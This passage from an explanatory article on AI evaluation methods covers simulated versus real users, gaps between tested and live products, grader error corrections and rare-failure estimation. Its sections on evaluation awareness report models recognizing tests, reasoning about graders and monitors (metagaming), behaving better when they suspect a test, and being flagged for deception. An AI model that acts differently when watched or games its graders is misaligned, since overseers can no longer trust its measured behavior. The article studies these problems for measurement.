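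The other four prompts came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. On the two knowledge questions, users received a wider spread of answers than the stateless models gave. But the researchers chose all four questions because their answers already varied without personalization, so the results don't show how often memory changes answers to factual questions in general. The study also used only 13 prompts and two small models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect in current products.

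To study benchmark scores on a larger scale, Wang's group built simulated users and gave models 514 knowledge questions. Some users were written profiles, and others were real WildChat conversations placed before the question. Scores varied more between ten such users than between ten ordinary runs, by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on one leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash always scored lower with the simulated users than without them. A randomly chosen conversation probably distracts a model more than a user's real history would, so this experiment tests sensitivity to irrelevant context as much as personalization.

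### How simulated users differ from people

Developers build simulated users in several ways. Laban's group gave theirs a list of facts to reveal, and ImpactBench gives its users a personality and a hidden goal. To imitate ordinary users, researchers often start from real chats. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took conversations from WildChat and, for each one, used a goal that a language model had written from the chat, such as getting a working program. A simulated user then talked with an assistant to pursue that goal until it ended the conversation or reached a length limit.

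To compare simulators with people, Mehri's group had a language model describe how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The group sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. The score, a Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of users behave identically and rises the more they differ. The baseline is the score between real users and other real users who had similar goals.

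| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

None of the 24 simulators came close to the baseline. They imitated the content of people's requests fairly well but differed more from real users in style and in how they responded to the assistant. UserLM-8b's good result for writing is partly suspect, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A combination of two simulators that behave differently came closer to real users than either did alone, which suggests that each covers too narrow a range of behavior.

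Simulated users often reveal more of what they want at the start of a conversation than real users do. In the real conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) examined, people revealed on average 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while simulators based on GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed much more. A third of the real users' messages only repeated information they had already given.

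Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how differences between simulated and real users affect test results. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight, with a customer service agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%.

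The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators tended to try another approach. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou's group attributes this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. Instructing GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study made some habits more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

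The gap in success rates may exaggerate the agent's difficulties with people. A task counts as successful only if the customer database ends up in exactly the expected state, so it fails if a participant accepts a different but reasonable solution. Participants judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the test scored as failures. They were also paid to follow a script, and customers spending their own money might be more careful or more impatient.

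Two other comparisons are more favorable to simulators. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) had three people and four language models take the same role in 36 tasks, and the assistant's pass rates were similar with both. The role consisted mainly of carrying out instructions, which leaves less room for human habits than deciding what to ask for and when. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), changing the simulator altered how the conversations went, but an agent did better with a simulated user's help than alone with all four simulators. Simulators may therefore show the direction of a large effect even when they get the rate wrong.

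Simulated users can make the measured rate too high or too low. Cooperative simulators make an agent look more capable than it is with real customers. Adversarial ones, like those in ImpactBench and OpenAI's self-harm tests, probably make a model look less safe than it is with typical users, because few people try repeatedly to provoke a harmful reply. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

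### Why extra turns did not improve OpenAI's forecasts

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in predicting live failure rates when they simulated several turns instead of generating a single reply. They published no figures for the comparison, so a modest benefit remains possible. The result is less surprising than it seems, even though conversations change a model's performance a lot.

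Laban's group compared a complete instruction with one that unfolds over a conversation. Williams's group started from real conversations and compared simulating one new reply with simulating several. A prefix from the middle of a real conversation already contains the user's corrections, pushback and personal details, as often as they occur in practice. Simulating more turns therefore adds only the effect of the new model's own earlier replies, which matters if the conversation would have gone differently with that model.

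How much this matters depends on how strongly one bad reply leads to another. Let *a* be the new model's chance of failing after a good reply and *b* its chance after a bad one, and let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the old model's live failure rate. If the new model answers the old model's conversations, its failure rate will be about

$$\hat r = (1 - r_{\text{old}})\,a + r_{\text{old}}\,b,$$

whereas its own live rate would settle at

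$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{a}{1 - b + a}.$$

The earlier model fails 0.2% of the time after a good reply and 80% of the time after a bad one, for a live rate of about 1%. If its successor were half as likely to start failing (*a* = 0.1%) but just as likely to continue, its live rate would be 0.5%. On the old model's conversations, however, it would fail 0.9% of the time, because it would continue many failures that it would not have started. The test would therefore predict a drop of about a tenth when the live rate would halve. If a bad reply raised the chance of another to only 5% and the live rates stayed the same, the test would estimate 0.53% for a true rate of 0.5%, and simulating more turns could hardly improve the estimate.

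Whether a model produces harassment or sexual content probably depends mostly on what the user asks for, so persistence may be weak for many of the failures that Williams's group tracked. Their results also suggest that its effect was limited. GPT-5.4's failure rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. That gap includes the influence of the earlier replies and any change in what users asked, although the two could have partly canceled out. The group's largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product, which extra turns would not fix.

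Simulating more turns also means replacing real users' messages with artificial ones. If the simulated user is too polite, clear or persistent, the error this introduces can outweigh the benefit of letting the conversation develop.

Sycophancy is a more likely exception than disallowed content, because a model that has already taken a user's side would have to contradict itself to stop. Companies could check this in an A/B test by comparing two models' failure rates at each turn of the conversation. The opening messages come from comparable groups of users, so a difference in the first replies reflects the models. If the difference grows in later turns, the models' replies are probably changing the conversations, though companies would also have to check whether one model's users leave sooner.

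## Differences between the tested model and the live product, and models that recognize tests

Even a test that used exactly the conversations users have could measure the wrong rate, because the tested system differs from the live product. In a product like ChatGPT, the company adds a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), filters and tools to the language model. It also decides which model answers each user and how long that model reasons, and it runs everything on servers that sometimes malfunction.

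The table shows how each difference would usually move the offline failure rate above or below the live one. Most of these directions are inferred from what each part does, not from experiments.

| What differs | Usual difference | Offline failure rate compared with live |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The test omits it or uses an older one | Too high or too low |
| Filters | The test omits them | Too high for content they block |
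| Choice of model | The test covers one model, the product uses several | Too low if many users get a weaker model |
| Reasoning effort | The test uses one fixed setting | Usually too high at the lowest setting, too low at the highest |
| Tools | The test lacks web search | Too high for hallucination |
| Model version | One name covers several versions | Too high or too low |
| Serving software | Only some live servers have a fault | Too low |

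OpenAI leaves system-level safeguards out of its hard-prompt tests because it wants the model itself to behave acceptably, which is sensible, since filters can fail. How much this omission inflates the failure rate relative to the live product depends on the user. ChatGPT further restricts sexual content and gore for users it predicts are under 18, so the same bad reply might reach an adult but not a teenager. These filters probably matter little for sycophancy and hallucination, because a filter that looks for graphic content won't stop a reply that wrongly blames someone's partner.

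The reasoning effort used in a test can make a model look better or worse than it is in live use. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest deployed setting but its capability tests at the highest. If longer reasoning reduces failures, the safety results somewhat overstate failures for paying users who choose a higher setting, while the capability results are better than most users get. Both choices are cautious, but the combined results don't describe the model at any setting a user can choose.

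A product can also serve several models. GPT-5 launched with a router that sent some requests to a quick model and others to a reasoning model. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol the default for Plus and Pro subscribers and gave users on its free and cheaper plans a different default, apparently the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. On factual questions typical of ChatGPT, Sol cut the error rate by roughly 60% and Luna by roughly 30%. If Luna wrote 80% of the replies and both groups asked similar questions, errors across ChatGPT would fall by only about 36%.

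A model's full name may not identify which version OpenAI tested. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol runs in ChatGPT's ordinary chats, while the July version remains in the coding agent Codex. The original version of GPT-5.5 Instant failed 16.4% of the hard prompts about sexual content, while the May update failed 1.1% and the June update failed 3.0%.

Companies also change the system prompt while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues warn that these updates, as well as changes in what users ask, may explain some of the variation in failure rates during a single model's deployment. Tools also cause errors, both in measuring hallucination without web access and in forecasting live rates.

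### How Claude Code got worse while passing Anthropic's tests

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, and Anthropic's tests failed to prevent each one for a different reason.

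The first change, on March 4, reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The tests had correctly detected the loss of quality, but they couldn't show how much users would mind it.

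The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it deleted all but the latest reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working but no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

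A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within an hour would never trigger this bug. Anthropic's staff were also using a slightly different product, with an internal message queue experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

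The third change was a system prompt instruction, added on April 16, that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

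Such a drop is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 80% of coding tasks without the instruction and 77% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a developer would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each prompt, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. The choice of tasks also matters, because a length limit may hurt performance only on problems that need a long explanation.

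The live evidence was also hard to interpret because the changes affected different users at different times. The complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The developer interface was unaffected throughout, so anyone who benchmarked the same models through it would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, test every change to the system prompt more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. The first seems especially useful, because adding test questions would not expose a fault that exists only in the public product.

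### Server faults in 2025

Anthropic had missed an earlier decline in Claude's performance that came from its servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes it to three faults. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output on some machines, and the third was an error in the software that translates the model's calculations for one type of chip. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

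The timing made the problem harder to recognize. According to Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected since August 5, and the problem grew from August 29. Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that grades only the final answer can pass a reply with an error in the middle that a user would notice. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers had trouble finding examples of the decline.

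Averaging also dilutes faults that affect only some requests. If a fault doubled the error rate from 5% to 10% on 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise only to 5.8%. A test with a thousand prompts couldn't reliably distinguish that increase from chance, even if it ran on the same servers the public uses.

Neither incident was specifically about sycophancy or hallucination, and Anthropic didn't publish live failure rates that would show how large the declines were. But the same faults could affect either behavior. For instance, a model that has lost its earlier reasoning might misreport what it did ten minutes ago.

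### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A test that reproduces every part of the product can still give a misleading result if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its answers, or worse because it concludes that nobody in the scenario is real.

Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

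- **Detection.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the complete record of a conversation or task and classified it as a test or real use.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitoring model checked whether GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned that it was being evaluated for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about how someone would grade, reward or oversee the model's behavior.

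Metagaming is broader than stated awareness of being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and can be wrong about what the grader wants. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming even in a real conversation.

| GPT-5.2 conversations or tasks | Classified as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
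|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

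The detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of production and replayed conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook a production conversation for a test, the user was usually testing ChatGPT informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

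These rates don't show that GPT-5.2 recognized the tests while taking them. The detector had to choose between a test and real use, but nothing prompted GPT-5.2 to make that choice while it did the task. On AIME, the detector recognized nearly every problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading on fewer than one in fifty.

The 26.8% figure for stated awareness also comes almost entirely from one test, which is about sabotaging safety evaluations and supplied more than half of the scheming samples. GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 44% of its replies on that test, and in none of its replies on eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

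Detection rates also depend on how the question is worded. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the records from two tests of coding and office work as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but above 89% when asked about the origin of the same records.

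Li's group compared models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test a higher score than a random real conversation. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three large American companies scored highest in its family. GPT-5.2's detection rates correspond to about 0.97, but the two studies used different tests and conversations. The scores also depend on which model wrote the replies. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so the scores may partly reflect writing style.

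Li and colleagues treat the awareness measured by asking models directly as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. Stated awareness is a lower limit, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Internal measurements support treating stated awareness as a lower limit. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models partly distinguished test prompts from real ones. On a test of honesty, however, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

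### Recognizing a test and behaving differently

Recognition biases a measurement only if it changes the model's behavior. Let *a* be the share of conversations that the model takes for tests, $r_{\text{aware}}$ its failure rate in those, and $r_{\text{unaware}}$ its failure rate in the rest. If everything else about the conversations is equal, then

$$R_{\text{offline}} - R_{\text{live}} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{live}})(r_{\text{aware}} - r_{\text{unaware}}).$$

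Suppose a model flatters users 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 4% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes every test and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the offline rate will be 2% and the live rate 3.9%. The two rates will be the same if either the model flatters equally often whether or not it suspects a test, or it suspects a test equally often offline and live. The similar detection rates for replayed and real conversations are reassuring because they suggest the second condition roughly holds.

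There is good evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior in some safety tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing these features might also impair the model in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if recognizing tests had improved its behavior.

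The effect doesn't always go in that direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined a model's reasoning about potentially harmful requests. The model complied much more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. OpenAI likewise found metagaming alongside both good and bad behavior.

The effect of recognizing a test is also hard to separate from the effect of a prompt's wording. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, added different introductions to the same harmful requests. On average, open-weight models complied less when told that a grader would assess the response, but their compliance fell by about as much when they were told that the situation was real. Perhaps both statements simply made the models more careful. Most of the study's measures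 of awareness were only weakly related to one another. The one robust exception was a strong correlation between a model's ability to recognize tests and how much these changes in framing affected its behavior.

GPT-5's deception fell further on tests than in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness might also be one reason for this gap, but the tests' similarity to the model's training could be enough to explain it.

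### What this means for sycophancy and hallucination

Most of this evidence comes from harmful requests and from scenarios in which a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work, so it applies only loosely to conversations in which a user wants an opinion on a quarrel. None of the tests in Williams's comparison measured sycophancy. Sets of hard prompts that use real conversations also probably contain fewer obvious signs of a test than a coding exercise does.

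The closest evidence on sycophancy measures how often models mention being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) gave 15 models cues about a preference, either from the user or through a tool, a setup that resembles a sycophancy test with a stated opinion. Eleven of the models treated the interaction as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces, whatever the type of cue. The average was 2.7% for cues from the user and 0.9% for cues from a tool.

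If only those 2.7% of conversations were affected, awareness could change the measured rate of sycophancy by at most 2.7 percentage points. The effect could be larger if the model also recognized tests without saying so. A model that had learned what sycophancy tests look like could resist pressure in them and still give in to real users, which would make the offline rate too low.

Recognizing a test can't supply a fact the model lacks, but it can affect whether the model guesses, and so change the measured hallucination rate. A model that treats a short factual question as an exam might guess because exams usually reward guessing, which would make the offline rate too high. If it instead suspects a test of honesty, it might decline to answer more often than it would with a user, which would make the rate too low. Williams's monitor rated metagaming as having almost no influence on GPT-5.2's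 decisions in AIME and OpenAI-Proof QA. This is mildly reassuring, although neither test was designed to measure hallucination. Developers could check more directly by asking the same factual questions in an exam format and within ordinary conversations, then comparing how often the model answers wrongly and how often it declines.

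## Grader errors and rare behaviors

A grader accurate enough for a set of hard prompts can still give a badly wrong failure rate on live traffic. If a model fails on 30% of the test prompts, most of the replies the grader flags will be real failures. If it fails in 0.3% of real conversations, nearly all replies are fine, and if the grader wrongly flags even a small share of them, those false flags can outnumber the real failures.

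Three numbers describe a grader that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity *s*, also called recall, is the share of bad replies that it flags. Its false-positive rate φ is the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. Its precision is the share of flagged replies that are actually bad. If the true failure rate is *r*, the grader flags a share

$$f = s\,r + \varphi\,(1 - r)$$

of all replies, and its precision is $s\,r/f$. Precision therefore depends on how common the behavior is, even if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. The table shows an invented grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

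| | Hard-prompt set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 30% | 0.3% |
| Real failures flagged, per 100,000 replies | 27,000 | 270 |
| Good replies flagged, per 100,000 replies | 700 | 997 |
| Flagged rate | 27.7% | 1.27% |
| Precision | 97% | 21% |

The flagged rate is slightly below the true rate on the test and four times the true rate in live traffic, so a hundredfold difference looks like a 22-fold one. False flags also make changes look smaller. If the true live rate rose from 0.3% to 0.5%, an increase of two thirds, the flagged rate would rise by only 14%.

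Real graders have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether the citations in a paper are genuine. If 2% of citations were fabricated, GPT-5.1's precision would be 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged would be genuine. *HALLMARK* notes that the checkers would rank the same at any prevalence, because the ranking depends only on how sensitivity compares with the false-positive rate. This holds as long as both rates carry over to real papers, whose citations may be easier or harder to check than the benchmark's. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested models as monitors that predict unethical actions. With an assumed 8% of cases being bad, no model both caught at least 75% of the bad cases and reached a precision of 70%.

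### Correcting the rate of flagged deception

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{f - \varphi}{s - \varphi}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below $\varphi/(\varphi + 1 - s)$. For the invented grader that threshold is about 9%, which is why its estimates were off in opposite directions on the test and in live traffic.

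The correction can matter a lot for OpenAI's deception monitor, which flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It is not safe to assume that the flagged rates are the rates of deception, or that the 81% is a general property of the monitor, though a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, assumes both.

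If half of the internal set was deceptive, then in every 1,000 conversations the monitor would flag 420 of the 500 deceptive ones. With a precision of 81%, it would also flag about 99 of the 500 honest ones, a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate in production, it would have flagged far more than 2.1% of GPT-5's replies, the share it actually flagged. The figures fit only if less than about 10% of the internal set was deceptive, or if its honest conversations were more likely to cause false alarms than ordinary ones. In either case, the 81% doesn't measure the monitor's precision on production traffic.

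The correction requires the false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, which OpenAI did not publish. The table keeps sensitivity at 84% and tries several values.

| Assumed false-positive rate | o3, corrected | GPT-5 Thinking, corrected | Ratio | Precision of GPT-5's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 2.7 | 77% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.5 | 53% |
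| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 28 | 5% |

Correcting for a false-positive rate of 0.6% would raise the ratio to 2.8, which matches the smallest drop on OpenAI's three deception tests. The same correction would hardly change the test results, because o3 was deceptive in about half or more of its replies there. Some of the gap between the tests and ordinary use may therefore come from false positives rather than from differences in the kinds of deception involved.

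Measuring such a small false-positive rate takes many labels. If OpenAI had people check 1,000 honest replies and they found five false flags, the uncertainty in that 0.5% would by itself add a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way to GPT-5's corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between honest and deceptive replies. Under that rule, with GPT-5's flagged rate, a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the split is about eight honest replies for each deceptive one.

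### Graders that make different errors on different models

The corrected ratios also assume that the monitor was equally accurate on o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI reported only one precision and one recall, but the monitor read each model's reasoning, and the two models may reason in different styles.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Two graders marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to test questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected labels from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

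The correction failed because Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between its sensitivity and false-positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

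In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate and the grader's quality did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends that developers report a grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for each model, and make weaker claims when these rates are poor or differ a lot between models.

GPT-5 is probably less deceptive than o3, as OpenAI reported, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.5% for both models, GPT-5 would be as deceptive as o3 only if the monitor caught about 32% of GPT-5's deception and 84% of o3's.

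### Combining human and model labels

Developers can also correct a grader without estimating its sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels. The grader labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the developer subtracts the grader's average error in that sample:

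$$\hat r = f_{\text{large}} - (f_{\text{small}} - h_{\text{small}}),$$

where $f$ is the share that the grader flags and $h$ is the share that people flag.

Suppose a grader flags 9.0% of 100,000 replies as sycophantic. In a random sample of 1,000 that people also label, the grader flags 8.8% and people flag 7.0%. The grader's rate is 1.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 9.0 − 1.8 = 7.2%. If 2.5% of the sample were flagged only by the grader and 0.7% only by people, the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 using the human labels alone. Matching that smaller margin without the grader would take about a thousand more human labels.

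A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the model labels get:

$$\hat r = h_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{large}} - f_{\text{small}}).$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. A poor grader gets a λ close to zero, so its errors have little effect on the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any general method can be for yes-or-no labels.

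Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the older correction, because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the behavior is more or less common in the human-labeled sample than in the large one. The older correction still works in that case, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both samples. It is therefore the better choice for a developer who has human labels only for a hard-prompt set, though the assumption is doubtful if the good replies in that set are unusually easy to mistake for bad ones. Having people label a random sample of live traffic and then using PPI++ is a safer way to estimate live rates.

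Using model labels doesn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. Lee's group tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

These methods help little in measuring a very rare behavior if people label only a small random sample. If 5 replies per 100,000 are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.1%, the sample will contain about one false flag, and each additional false flag will shift the estimate by 100 per 100,000. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which items people label, reports that its confidence intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare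 events.

### How many replies a rare behavior requires

The same false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 100 false flags to at most five real ones in every 100,000 replies. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not break its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would account for about a fifth of them. In reporting on psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers for such rare conversations.

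A low flagged rate limits how many false flags there can be. Williams and colleagues report that their grader flagged 3.7 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies for self-harm, so its false-positive rate can't have been much above 3.7 per 100,000. People could read all of the roughly 26 flagged replies in an afternoon and remove the false flags.

The failures that the grader missed are much harder to find. If it caught only half of the real failures, the other half would be among about 700,000 unflagged replies. People would have to read about 80,000 of those replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missed failures.

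That figure comes from a simple rule. If a behavior occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random replies is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so a developer who finds no failures in 100,000 replies can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation in reverse for their WildChat sample, where a failure with that rate has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

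Williams's group set a stricter standard for new kinds of failure. They assumed their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could rule out new failures more common than 2.9 per 100,000, a limit nearly seven times higher than the simple rule gives.

Estimating a rate takes many more replies than detecting a failure. Allowing only for chance, the 26 flagged self-harm replies are compatible with an underlying rate of 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.1's rate of 5.5 came from 11 flagged replies in about 200,000 conversations, which gives a range of 2.7 to 9.8. A developer needs about 1.9 million replies, with about 96 failures among them, to estimate a rate of 5 per 100,000 to within 20%, and even more replies to compare two versions.

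Stratified sampling finds more failures with the same number of labels by concentrating them where failures are likely, but it is much less effective at proving that few others exist. For example, a million replies might contain 50 real failures, with 40 of them in the 1% that an inexpensive model rates riskiest. A random sample of 20,000 replies will contain about one failure. If people instead label all 10,000 risky replies and 10,000 of the others, they will find the 40. They will probably find none in the second group, and by the rule above, that is compatible with nearly 300 failures among all the replies outside the riskiest 1%.

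*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run every day for more than a year. It estimates what share of the content users view breaks a platform's rules. It samples widely viewed and risky content more heavily, then weights the results to correct for this. A language model labels the sample, and the platform checks those labels against a trusted set. The system measures content hosted on a platform, but the same design would work for chatbot replies.

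### Estimating failures that don't appear in the sample

A model can answer a prompt well once and badly the next time, so one good reply doesn't show that the prompt is safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave their most likely answers, each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

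Ten thousand tries per prompt is expensive, so Angell's group used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from this altered model, and reweighted them:

$$\hat p(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid h)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i \mid h)}\; g(h, y_i).$$

Here *h* is the prompt, $y_i$ is one of *k* sampled replies, and *g* is 1 if the grader labels the reply harmful. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to match its results, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in two small models. It requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders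 can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different problem, which is that users will send far more prompts than a developer can test. For each test prompt they measured the probability *p* that the model would produce a harmful output, even if it usually didn't. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts. On a suitable scale the growth is close to a straight line:

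$$-\log(-\log p_{\max}) \approx c \log n + d,$$

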